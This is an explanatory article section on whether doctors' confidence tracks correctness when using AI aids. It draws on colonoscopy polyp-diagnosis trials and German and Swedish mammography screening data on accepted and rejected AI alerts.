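A doctor's confidence in a diagnosis can determine the treatment. Under a "leave-in-situ" policy, a doctor who is highly confident that a tiny polyp in the lower bowel is harmless can leave it there. *A Narrative Review on the Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a study in which diagnosis with AI was accurate enough for such a policy, but adds that clinical experience and confidence were still necessary.

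The policy is only safe if high confidence reliably indicates a correct diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy* (2022) reports on 892 small polyps in 518 patients in Norway, Britain and Japan:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps needing removal that doctors recognised | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Harmless polyps that doctors recognised | 83.1% | 85.9% |
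| Diagnoses made with high confidence | 74.2% | 92.6% |

Confidence rose much more than accuracy. These percentages mean that doctors misjudged about 132 polyps without AI and 110 with it. Without AI, they had less than high confidence in about 230 diagnoses, which could in principle have included all 132 errors. With AI, they had less than high confidence in only about 66, so even if all of those were wrong, they must have made at least 44 errors with high confidence.

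This doesn't prove that the AI made high confidence less reliable, because people may have made many errors with high confidence without it too. To find out, researchers would need to compare accuracy at each level of confidence, with and without AI.

*Artificial Intelligence for Real-Time Prediction of the Histology of Colorectal Polyps* (Rex, Bhavsar-Burke and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial in which 49 doctors predicted the laboratory result for small polyps before and after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers made separate estimates by confidence level. Across 2,695 polyps, the AI made almost no difference to the share of precancerous polyps that doctors recognised (90.7% before and 90.8% after), but it helped them recognise more of the others (59.5% before and 64.7% after).

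These trials used real patients, but the stakes were somewhat lower than in ordinary practice. In the study of 892 polyps, doctors removed every polyp regardless of their diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis couldn't leave a dangerous one behind. Doctors might feel less sure that a polyp was harmless if they were going to leave it in the bowel.

### Accepted and rejected alerts in breast screening

Records from routine use can show how people act when their decisions have real consequences. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with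 AI support and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it.

Part of the system works much like a two-stage experiment:

1. The radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing any alert.
2. If the radiologist considers it unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the area of concern.
3. The radiologist accepts or rejects the alert.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to further tests for 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. In each of those 204 cases, at least one radiologist had first judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

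Radiologists also overrode some of the AI's "normal" labels. They discussed 8,032 of the mammograms with this label further and called back 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 1% of the women called back despite a "normal" label, compared with about 38% of those called back after radiologists accepted an alert.

These records measure reliance, not confidence. A radiologist who rejects an alert may be certain that the breast is healthy or only slightly inclined to think so. If radiologists had rated their confidence before each alert, researchers could have checked whether the ratings were lower for the 204 cancers than for the mammograms that turned out to be normal.

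The outcomes of rejected alerts are harder to establish. Unless the other radiologist raises a concern, the woman usually has no further tests, and a missed cancer may only appear later. If 3% of the 1,156 rejected alerts had pointed to real cancers, radiologists would have been sure enough to dismiss about 35 correct warnings. An analysis limited to women who had further tests could miss these errors and make radiologists' confidence look more reliable than it was.

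AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes the same difficulty in ScreenTrustCAD, a screening trial with 54,991 women. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, radiologists called the woman back 4.6% of the time, and 22% of those called back had cancer. When only one radiologist had flagged it, the figures were 14.2% and 3.4%. Radiologists therefore found about ten cancers per 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the AI and about five per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist, although they called back only a third as many women in the AI group.

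Radiologists may have been too sceptical of the AI, or may have correctly picked out its few good warnings. The trial's researchers planned to look for cancers that appeared between screenings, but had to wait until enough time had passed.

### What records of confidence could add

There appear to be no published records, for any AI system in routine use, that combine users' confidence with their overrides and confirmed outcomes. Hospitals may hold such data privately. The breast-screening records already contain first judgments, AI alerts, final decisions and many of the outcomes, so adding a confidence rating could make them far more useful for studying whether confidence tracks correctness.

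Such records could show how confidence works when disease is rare. In the German study, screening found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist who called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time. The difference between 99% and 99.9% confidence then matters, because it means one missed cancer per 100 "normal" readings instead of one per 1,000. A five-point scale would probably hide this difference, since radiologists would give almost every normal mammogram the top rating.

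Studying rare errors also requires a lot of data. The 119 radiologists in the German study each read an average of about 7,800 mammograms in 20 months, about 48 of them from women whom screening found to have cancer. A radiologist who missed one in seven of these cancers would have missed about seven. That is too few to judge one person's insight reliably, but researchers could average results across many radiologists.

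Records could also show whether people learn from delayed feedback. In the experiment with coloured dots, participants saw the right answer after every trial and learned to use the AI's confidence very well. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer until the woman's next screening, and by then may have forgotten the image and how sure they felt. Researchers could compare radiologists who receive regular summaries of their confidence and errors with those who don't.

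Comparing confidence with and without AI would still be difficult if users choose when to switch it on. Radiologists in the German study used the AI-supported software more often for mammograms that the AI classified as normal. Before adjustment, they called back more women with AI than without it (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), but after adjustment they called back slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3). Average confidence could be misleading in the same way, since people may feel surer with AI only because they use it on easier cases. Hospitals could avoid this by randomly choosing which examinations show the AI's output.
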